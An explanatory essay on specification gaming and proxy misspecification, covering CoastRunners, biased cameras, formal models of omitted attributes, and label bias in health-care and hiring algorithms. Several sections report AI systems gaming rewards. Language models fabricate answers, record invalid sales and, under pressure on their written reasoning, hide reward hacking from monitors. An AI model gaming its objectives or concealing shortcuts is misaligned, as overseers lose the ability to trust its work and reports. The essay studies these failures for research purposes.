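# Specification Gaming and Designers' Blind Spots in AI Systems

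## What specification gaming is, and how designers' blind spots differ from it

Specification gaming is behaviour by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that meets the literal terms of its task without achieving what its designers intended. Designers have to convey their intentions indirectly, by writing a score for the system to maximise, collecting examples for it to imitate or setting a test for it to pass. Whatever they leave out has no direct influence on what the system learns. Some omissions are deliberate, while others are blind spots, which are things that matter to the outcome but that the designers did not notice, measure or sample. A blind spot can make specification gaming possible, but it can also cause harm in a system that exploits no loophole.

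### A boat race and a webcam

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the point is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes what happened when OpenAI trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to score highly. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the agent's average score was 20 per cent above that of human players.

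The webcam was part of a Hewlett-Packard (HP) computer, and HP offered software that turned and zoomed the picture to keep the user's face in view. In a December 2009 video, the picture followed Wanda Zamen, who is white, but stayed still for her black colleague Desi Cryer, according to CNN's description, quoted in The Root's *HP Webcam Racially Profiles, Freezes in Fear*. HP's explanation, reprinted in The Register's *HP probes 'racist' webcams* (2009), was that the software measured the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and that too little light from the front might hide this contrast. When Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, tried the webcam, light in front of the user did make it work, but the darker a person's skin, the closer they seemed to have to sit, according to Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Tests "Racist" HP Webcam* (2009).

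No public account establishes exactly why HP's webcam failed to track Cryer's face. HP declined to tell Time how it had tested the webcam or how large a part it had played in designing the software, according to *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?* (January 2010). Engineers could write face-detection rules by hand or have a program derive them from sample photographs, and HP did not say which method its suppliers had used. Steve Russell, the founder of a company that made face recognition for security cameras, told Time that a racially inclusive set of photographs would not help if the rest of the system could not pick up the necessary detail. Time also reported that another company's software found Cryer's face in the same video, so the task was possible. MITRE's *Turning Lemons into Reflux*, part of a guide to AI failures, attributes early webcam failures of this kind to training photographs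 that showed only white people and to mostly white developers. That may be right, but neither HP's statements nor the press reports of the time establish it. They do show that HP sold a face tracker that needed better conditions for some customers than for others.

### From intention to objective

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on an objective, a formula that sums up its performance as a single number. In supervised learning, the model trains on labelled examples, such as photographs with the names of what they show. The model produces an answer for each photograph, the objective measures how far the answers are from the labels, and a program called the optimiser changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats many thousands of times.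 Reinforcement learning, which produced the boat's behaviour, uses no labels. An agent acts in an environment such as a game, receives a numerical reward for some of its actions, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought reward.

Both procedures refer to a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. Rudner and Toner (2021) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that an image classifier's objective is to make the fewest errors on a given set of training images, whereas its designers want it to classify any image correctly. They add that machine learning has made much of its progress on tasks for which good-enough proxies are fairly easy to find. Using a proxy is therefore a mistake only when it diverges from the goal and nobody has allowed for that.

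The specification is everything designers use to tell a system what to do: the objective, the labels, the training data, the environment and the tests. In 2018 Ortega and Maini distinguished the ideal specification, which is what the designers want, from the design specification, which is what they build. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses this distinction and attributes misspecification to the gap between the two. Suppose, as in an example from Rudner and Toner, that a robot has to move a mug. The ideal specification is that it puts the mug in its place promptly and breaks nothing. The design specification might be a formula that rewards distance from other objects and deducts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does in use, and errors in the formula may not appear until then.

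For the boat, the ideal specification was a fast finish, the design specification was the game's score, and the revealed specification was circling a lagoon. The webcam is harder to classify because an ideal specification covers only what the designers want. If HP had never wanted the camera to work for Cryer, its failure would not have departed from the company's ideal. But HP told the public that it aimed to give all its customers, whom it called ethnically diverse, a high-quality experience. If that was true, HP wanted the camera to work for Cryer and failed to build one that did. The failure was then due to a blind spot rather than indifference, in which the designers' own aims leave people out.

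### Loopholes and narrow requests

Specification gaming occurs when an optimiser finds a loophole in its objective. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block sits on another block, but also when it lies upside down. The agent turned the block over, which was much easier than lifting and placing it. A fuller reward would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Such conditions are omitted attributes, features of the outcome that people value but the objective leaves out. A theorem describes when optimisation will sacrifice them. "Gaming" does not imply that the agent wished to cheat, since training strengthens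 whatever behaviour earns reward, including turning the block over.

Faithful reproduction is another kind of failure, in which a system does just what its data and objective specify, but that specification is too narrow. The Nikon Coolpix S630, another camera in Time's article, warned photographers when someone had blinked. It repeatedly gave this warning for Joz Wang, a Taiwanese-American consultant, and her brother, though their eyes were open. The camera analysed a reduced image in which an eye might be only a few pixels wide, so the warning needed a cut-off. A cut-off that catches half-closed eyes will also catch narrow ones, so avoiding those false alarms means missing half-blinks. The camera gained nothing from its false alarms; it applied a rule that suited some faces better than others. Nikon did not answer questions about the design, so it is unclear whether its engineers considered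 this trade-off.

A weak learning algorithm may never discover an intricate loophole, so it may stay closer to what the designers intended than a strong one does. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides some direct evidence from language models. The researchers built eight settings in which a model could score well by unintended means, and every frontier model they tested did so at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with increases ranging from 32 to 170 per cent. Part of that rise reflects ability, because some of the earlier models could not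 get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

When a request is merely too narrow, a stronger algorithm has no loophole to discover. If the training data are unrepresentative, meaning that their mix of people or conditions differs from the mix the system will meet in use, a stronger algorithm fits the same data more closely but does not supply the people missing from them. A system need not copy the prejudice of whoever produced its data, however. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) presents an economic model in which the bias reverses. Police records contain search results only for the people officers chose to search. If officers search African Americans on weaker grounds, a larger share of those they search will be innocent, the records will make African Americans look less suspicious, and an algorithm trained on the records will favour them. The result is theoretical and depends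 on how the prejudice enters the data, but it is reason enough to measure a system's errors rather than infer them from who produced its data.

Specification gaming often depends on a designer's blind spot. Krakovna and colleagues write that the false assumptions agents exploit are more likely than not to be details that "simply never occurred to the designer". The layout of the targets in CoastRunners was one such detail. But gaming can also occur without a blind spot. In one setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave a model several tasks, and the file describing one of them was empty. They told the model that the checking program tested only whether every task had an answer in the right form. A model that made up an answer without mentioning the empty file was gaming the specification, even though the researchers had put the flaw there on purpose.

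### Whether biased data counts as specification gaming

Taken literally, the definition of specification gaming fits Nikon's camera about as well as OpenAI's boat, because both did what their makers had specified but not what their makers wanted. Researchers disagree about how broadly to apply the term, and the answer depends largely on what they count as the specification.

On the broad view, misspecification can occur in nearly everything designers supply. Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment along with the reward. Kenton and colleagues add the data, the training process and the designers' failure to say what should happen in unfamiliar conditions. They therefore count web text full of biases and factual errors as a misspecified training set for a language model. They don't call the resulting bias "gaming", which they treat separately as the exploitation of a flawed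 reward.

The strict view stops there too. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the public list that Victoria Krakovna started in 2018, is for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, put the idea in mathematical form. Write P(a) for the proxy reward that an agent can expect from behaving in manner a, and T(a) for the true reward, the one its designers care about. The proxy is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, a and b, such that

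P(b) > P(a) but T(b) < T(a).

In the boat example, a is finishing the race and b is circling the lagoon. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions that rank behaviours differently can rule out such gaming only if one of them is constant, meaning it gives the same reward for everything. Almost any imperfect reward therefore has a loophole, though the proof does not show whether training will find it. The definition does not involve training data.

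An experiment in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) shows why it matters whether the training environment counts as part of the specification. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that went in the wrong order, and the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward. Shah and colleagues hold that the specification was correct, since the reward was right throughout, and that the agent had learned the wrong goal, a failure they call goal misgeneralisation. Someone who counts the training environment as part of the specification would reply that the specification was incomplete, because the environment never included an unreliable guide. Both descriptions are accurate, but an engineer would look for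 the problem in a different place depending on which one they used.

The broad view has the advantage of keeping designers answerable for everything they supply, so a company cannot say that its objective was sound and only the data were at fault. Philosophers have a similar argument about algorithmic bias, and *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) concludes that bias can arise in algorithm design and model building as well as in data gathering. The strict view preserves a warning specific to optimisation, that a better optimiser can make the outcome worse. It also suggests a way to find problems, by checking high scores for odd behaviour. That check would have missed the webcam's fault, because the webcam worked normally for Zamen.

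The boundary between specification gaming and designers' blind spots will never be sharp. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour and separates gaming a training signal from breaking the constraints of an environment, but it describes these categories as somewhat overlapping. MITRE distinguishes failures of data from failures in which an AI pursues its objective too literally. It places in the second group a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared only in the photographs of cancerous lesions, although this was surely a failure of data too.

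It seems best to define "specification" broadly and "gaming" strictly. From here on, the specification includes data, environment and tests, and specification gaming is behaviour that exploits a loophole in any part of it. "Reward hacking" means the same thing, although some researchers use it only for what happens during reinforcement learning. A system that reproduces a narrow or biased request is misspecified, but it is not gaming the specification. Rudner and Toner make much the same distinction when they class Amazon's résumé-rating tool, which learned from past hiring to mark women down, as misspecification.

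### Error rates within groups

A boat going in circles is easy to notice, but the effects of a narrow request may show only in numbers, and only if someone breaks them down by group. Face recognition, for example, compares two images and reports whether they show the same person. (The webcam used face detection, a simpler task that only determines whether and where there is a face.) The software computes a similarity score and reports a match when the score is above a match threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The group error rate is the rate of either error within one group of people, not the average over everyone. The counts in this table are invented.

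| Group | Same-person pairs | False negatives | Different-person pairs | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 9,000 | 9 (0.1%) |
| B | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 1,000 | 10 (1%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 140 (1.4%) | 10,000 | 19 (0.19%) |

The system is right in more than 99 per cent of comparisons, yet it fails to recognise members of group B five times as often as members of group A, and mistakes them for someone else ten times as often. The average hides this because only one pair in ten comes from group B. With equal numbers from each group, the average false negative rate would be 3 per cent instead of 1.4. Disaggregated evaluation, which reports results for each group as well as the average, reveals the difference, as the Gender Shades audit did for commercial face analysis in 2018. How much each error matters depends on the use. A false negative may lock someone out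 of a phone, whereas a false positive in a police search can direct suspicion at a stranger.

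## What optimisation does to values left out of the objective

Leaving an attribute out of an objective does not by itself harm it, since training a system for one purpose may improve other things or leave them unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omitted attribute must suffer. If everything people value draws on the same limited resources, a system that keeps improving what its objective includes will eventually take resources from what the objective leaves out.

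### A model of scarce resources

The model has a human, who stands for any designer, and a robot, which stands for any AI system. The human cares about L attributes of the world, and a state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. True utility, U(s), increases with each attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also increases with each attribute, so once the robot reaches C(s) = 0, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

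Listing all L attributes would be impractical, so the human gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of them (J < L). The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model includes no other assumptions about how the robot works, so the results hold for any algorithm.

By Theorem 1, if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. To see why, suppose the robot stopped while one unmentioned attribute was still slightly above its floor. Lowering that attribute would free part of the budget, which the robot could spend on an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so it was not yet at its maximum and the robot would not have stopped. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that ending at the floor need not be bad, because the floor may be tolerable.

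Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which fully optimising any incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it mentions will bring true utility down to a given level u or below, however low u is. The first is that the states that are both possible and at least as good as u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, it reaches a state that is either impossible or worse than u. The second is that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough lower bound.

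The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. A state is acceptable if its utility is at least u. From the acceptable state with the highest proxy score, the robot can still shift a little from the unmentioned attribute to one in the proxy, because the unmentioned attribute's minimum is low. This raises the proxy score above that of every acceptable state, so a robot that reaches the proxy's maximum must end up in an unacceptable state.

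The first condition rules out cases where one attribute can be traded for another indefinitely without losing utility. Suppose there are only two attributes, x and y, that utility is x + y, and that x + y cannot exceed 10. A robot that maximises x can reduce y without limit while utility stays at 10, because each unit of y lost allows one more unit of x, which is worth the same. Theorem 2 does not apply here because it requires trades to get worse as they continue, with each extra unit of an attribute either adding less utility or requiring more of another to be given up.

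### A recommender in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

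Suppose, for illustration, that the service begins with a chronological feed at (1, 1, 7, 7), low on revenue and engagement quality but high on diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can go below 0. Suppose also that the robot raises the first two attributes equally and lowers the other two equally.

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
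|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises from start to finish, while true utility climbs to 20 and then drops below where it began. The turning point depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, which is roughly the utility gained by putting one more unit of budget into a given attribute. In this example, an attribute with the value v has a sensitivity of 1/(2v). At the start that is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so moving budget from diversity to revenue adds seven times as much utility as it removes. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the sensitivities are equal, and moving more budget to revenue after that lowers true utility.

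Early success would mislead the designers of this system because the proxy was a good one when they chose it. Revenue and engagement quality were then the two attributes most worth raising. True utility rose for the first two-thirds of the proxy's rise, so a designer who checked would have found the service improving. Even a designer who could measure well-being, and saw it fall from 7 to 5, might reasonably have accepted the loss. The proxy became a bad one because optimisation changed the conditions it was chosen for. The worst damage also came very late, with true utility falling below its starting level only in about the last 1 per cent of the proxy's rise.

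### When the assumptions hold

How much the recommender loses depends on the floor and the starting point. A floor of 0 limits the damage, whereas the unlimited losses in Theorem 2 require floors that are low enough. For a service that began at (10, 0, 0, 0), with only revenue, optimising the same proxy would raise utility from 10 to 14.1.

Many blind spots involve no competition for resources. Nothing in the public record suggests that HP's webcam had to track Desi Cryer badly to track Wanda Zamen well. A company can fix such a fault with more work, and the theorems do not predict that further optimisation will make it worse. Nikon's blink warning is closer to the model because it involves a trade-off between missed half-blinks and false alarms. Before applying the theorems to a real system, it is therefore worth checking which resources the omitted attribute would lose, and to which other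 attributes.

The assumption of full optimisation is also uncertain, because real training stops at some point and may never find a loophole. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to use reinforcement learning to make language models exploit flawed checks on their code. The models learned to do so very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly prompted them to look for exploits. By contrast, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding tasks that could be gamed. Both models reliably learned to game them, and the habit carried over to tasks with a different structure. The two projects used different tasks and training set-ups, so it is hard to say why their results differed.

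### Changing the objective along the way

The theorems also assume that the proxy never changes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to drop that assumption. In their revised model, the human checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. These checks are not enough on their own, because a sufficiently wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of diversity for very little revenue before the human had time to react. The only safe choice with such a robot is to switch it off at once.

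They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers unmentioned attributes only when this is needed to raise the proxy. Theorem 3 then guarantees that if the proxy consists of the J attributes with the highest current sensitivity, any small rise in the proxy also raises true utility. The human can repeat such steps, choosing a new proxy whenever the ranking changes. In the recommender example, the human keeps the original proxy until the state reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), which happens to be the best possible state, and then stops.

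A second remedy is to forbid the robot to change any unmentioned attribute. Any gain in the proxy then raises true utility, but no gain may be possible. With diversity and well-being frozen at 7, the recommender has only 2 of its 100 budget units left for the other attributes, which it already uses in the best way. Combining the remedies works better. In each round, the human lets the robot trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and freezes the rest. The recommender could first trade revenue against well-being, raising utility from 16 to 18, and then trade engagement quality against diversity, raising it to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure approaches the best possible state, provided returns diminish smoothly.

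For this to work, the human has to know how much each attribute matters at every stage, including community well-being, which the designers left out partly because it was hard to measure. The robot also has to move slowly enough for the human to react and must not interfere with changes to its objective. The most important limit is that the model does not account for blind spots. The human in the model leaves attributes out because listing them all is too much work. Real designers also leave out things they have never noticed, and revising the objective does not help with those until somebody points them out.

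Revising an objective can entrench its blind spots. Developers often train a language model against an evaluator, such as a reward model trained on people's judgments, and update the evaluator as the language model changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evaluator and the language model often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

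### Sudden drops in simulated agents

The recommender's utility declines smoothly, so an attentive designer at least has a chance to notice. Experiments soon suggested that designers of real agents might get less warning. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards for agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true reward, using neural networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

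Pan and colleagues sort the flaws into three types, using traffic as an example. A misweighted proxy includes the right attributes but gives them the wrong importance, for instance by penalising acceleration too lightly, which allows more carbon emissions. In an ontological error, the proxy measures the right idea by the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of average journey time. In an error of scope, the proxy applies a measure too narrowly. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion into local streets.

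For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. In the clearest case, the agent controlled some of the cars where a slip road joined a highway, and its reward was the average speed of traffic. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, slowing the others slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the average journey time also rose because the passengers on the slip road were stranded. A designer who had extrapolated from the smaller networks would not have predicted this.

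In the COVID-19 simulation, the proxy counted public health and the economy but ignored political cost. Larger networks kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but they did so by restricting people's lives earlier, before there were many visible signs of infection. Political cost is an omitted attribute in the sense of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Misweighted proxies, which still include every attribute, did less harm. Only one of the four lowered true reward as networks grew, compared with three of the four ontological errors. Nine proxies are too few to establish a pattern, and when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer instead of enlarging its network, true reward under one proxy that had seemed harmless rose at first and then fell, as in the recommender example.

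One proxy in Riverraid was an exception. It rewarded the pilot of a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. More capable agents survived longer, passed more checkpoints and scored more points, so the omitted attribute improved with the proxy. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything. In most of the simulations, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, even where optimising the proxy led to bad outcomes. A strong correlation in early tests is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise.

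### Experiments from 2026

The agents in those simulations were tiny compared with today's language models. The most systematic evidence on language models comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who compared models before and after reinforcement learning, a rough test of whether more optimisation brings more gaming. Averaged over the model pairs, the rate of gaming rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and by 43 per cent in the rest. The researchers suggest that the rise may have been larger in coding because so much of the training consisted of coding tasks. If so, gaming could spread as developers train models on a wider range of work.

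Letting a trained model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested at different levels of effort gamed their tasks more at high effort than at low, but in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less gaming. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to find an exploit and to decide against using it.

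Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried adding the missing conditions to the instructions, a simple version of updating the objective. When they told models in the empty-file setting to skip any task they could not do, made-up answers fell to below 3 per cent of runs for every model except Grok 4, which still gave them in 7 per cent. In another setting, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales, and telling it not to do so nearly eliminated the behaviour. Similar instructions helped less with programming problems in which one of the tests required a wrong answer. The researchers knew exactly which exploit to forbid, and they expect such instructions to work less well in ordinary use, where nobody knows every possible exploit. The frontier models they tested date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

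Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, studied a much simpler world in which every exploit was known. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of which are dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, up to 24, so it counts covered squares as clean. Osei trained one agent on the sensor's count alone. The agent reached a count of 23, covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

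Scarcity does not fully explain this result. A hand-written program that always carried dirt to the bin delivered an average of 3.6 loads out of 4 within the same time limit, and its sensor count averaged 23.9, so cleaning properly barely worsened the proxy score. But covering dirt with the rug takes a single action, whereas delivering it takes a long chain of correct ones, so an agent that learns by trial and error is likely to discover covering first. An omitted attribute can therefore suffer even when there is enough time for both it and the proxy, because neglecting it is easier to learn.

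Osei then trained a second agent with a penalty for covering dirt and for ending a run with an undelivered load. Its sensor count was 23, the same as the first agent's, but it delivered two loads and covered no dirt. In this world, the sensor's count rises by the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised acts, so the penalty exactly measures the gap between proxy and goal. If the designer stops a run after K penalised acts, deliveries can fall short of the sensor's gain by at most K. Osei proves this but did not train an agent under such a limit.

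The repair was less complete than it sounds. Osei writes that the second agent abandoned no dirt, but the paper's totals include one load that the agent picked up and never delivered. The training also combined the penalty with demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each batch of data. In an earlier version that gradually lost the demonstrations, the agent drifted back towards delivering nothing. Both agents worked on one fixed layout. Most importantly, the grid allowed only two exploits, so Osei could penalise both.

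Training can also hide a model's shortcuts instead of removing them. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training acted directly on the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions are a fair count of the shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

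In a comparable run in which training no longer acted on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. That pressure in effect treated the absence of suspicious words as a proxy for honest work and left out whether the reasoning accurately described what the model did. This damaged the evidence designers need to notice a problem and correct the objective.

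## Choosing the wrong thing to predict: health care, hiring and diagnosis

The label a model learns to predict is often a proxy for what its designers care about, and they assume the two are correlated. More data will not correct a wrong assumption, because extra examples only make the model better at predicting the label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the resulting error label bias. Sometimes the true target is impossible to observe, such as whether a person committed a crime. Other targets, such as a patient's detailed health needs, could be measured, but practical barriers prevent it.

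### Health spending as a measure of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, these algorithms cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used. It was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital in the study treated the prediction as a score for health need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for their patients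 above the 55th.

Suppose, as an invented example, the algorithm has learned that next year's spending is usually $1,000 plus 80 per cent of this year's, and the programme takes anyone whose predicted spending is above $8,000. Ruth and Helen have the same four chronic illnesses, equally severe. Ruth lives near a clinic and sees specialists regularly, whereas Helen works shifts, lives two bus rides away and goes only when she has to. Carl has two chronic illnesses and good access to care.

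| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Spending this year | Predicted spending next year | Actual spending next year | Place in programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | $12,000 | $10,600 | $10,600 | Yes |
| Helen | 4 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Carl | 2 | $9,000 | $8,200 | $8,200 | Yes |

Every prediction is exactly right, so a designer who checked them against spending would find nothing wrong. But Helen scores less than half as much as Ruth, and Carl gets a place ahead of Helen, because the scores are based on the false assumption that equally ill people cost the same.

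Obermeyer and colleagues looked for this error in the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared the number of active chronic conditions in patients with equal scores. At the automatic threshold, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health than white patients with the same score.

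The spending predictions, by contrast, were about equally good for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The algorithm would therefore have passed even a disaggregated evaluation that used spending as the measure of success. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients. All the patients were insured, so lack of insurance does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to research on patients' distrust of the health system and on doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

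The researchers ran a simulation to gauge the effect on places in the programme. They repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase is a measure of the problem's size, and no working algorithm has achieved it. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses, in which case the count understates the gap.

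### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The first predicted total spending, the second avoidable spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk, among those not used in training.

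| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, but the selected group then accounted for less of the total spending. That matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money, so spending was a defensible label. However, such programmes save money mostly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on some other kinds of care. Even a health system trying to save money might therefore do better to predict avoidable spending.

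The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and training process the same but tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a later version of the algorithm.

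According to Obermeyer and colleagues, researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Someone who knew that research, or who had gone without care because they lacked transport, could well have questioned the label earlier. But the label remained standard even though many people with varied training had the chance to object. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar algorithms, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used ones by how well they predicted cost.

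Doctors' behaviour is also evidence against relying on experience alone. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, while picking those with the most predicted illness would have produced 26.9 per cent. The doctors corrected only a little of the bias, even though they could see the patients' records. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have realised that a low score could reflect too little treatment. This is an interpretation, since nobody appears to have asked them, but a doctor who sees patients one at a time is poorly placed to notice a pattern across thousands. Obermeyer and colleagues could find it because they had the scores, spending and health records together.

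### Amazon's recruiting tool

The evidence on Amazon's hiring experiment is much thinner. Nearly all of it comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article that relied on five anonymous people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models rated applicants from one to five stars using some 50,000 terms from past résumés. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

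Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random.

It is unclear how much anyone used the tool. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* implies in its title that the tool was in regular use. Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them.

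The article also does not identify the label. Dastin reports only that the models learned from patterns in ten years of résumés, most of which came from men, though many accounts say they learned from Amazon's past hiring decisions. If 900 men and 100 women apply for jobs and the company hires a tenth of each group, marking down the word "women's" would not help a model predict who gets hired, because the word carries no information about the outcome. It would help if the company had hired women at a lower rate. If the label was instead something like resemblance to the résumés on file, the larger number of men would be enough to produce the bias, even if every past decision had been fair. A company would need to know which of these had caused the bias before it could choose a fix.

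Amazon's own staff discovered the bias within about a year. Dastin does not report who noticed it, what prompted them to look or how many women were on the team, so the case is poor evidence either way on whether a more varied team would have chosen a better label.

### Testing for the wrong target

Other organisations have made similar choices. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes an admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School that learned, from earlier decisions, to screen out women and racial minorities. It also describes how Britain's welfare department, trying to detect fraud, used any inaccuracy in a claim as the label, which put honest mistakes in the same class as deception. A good result when testing such an algorithm against its training label may only confirm that it has learned the wrong thing.

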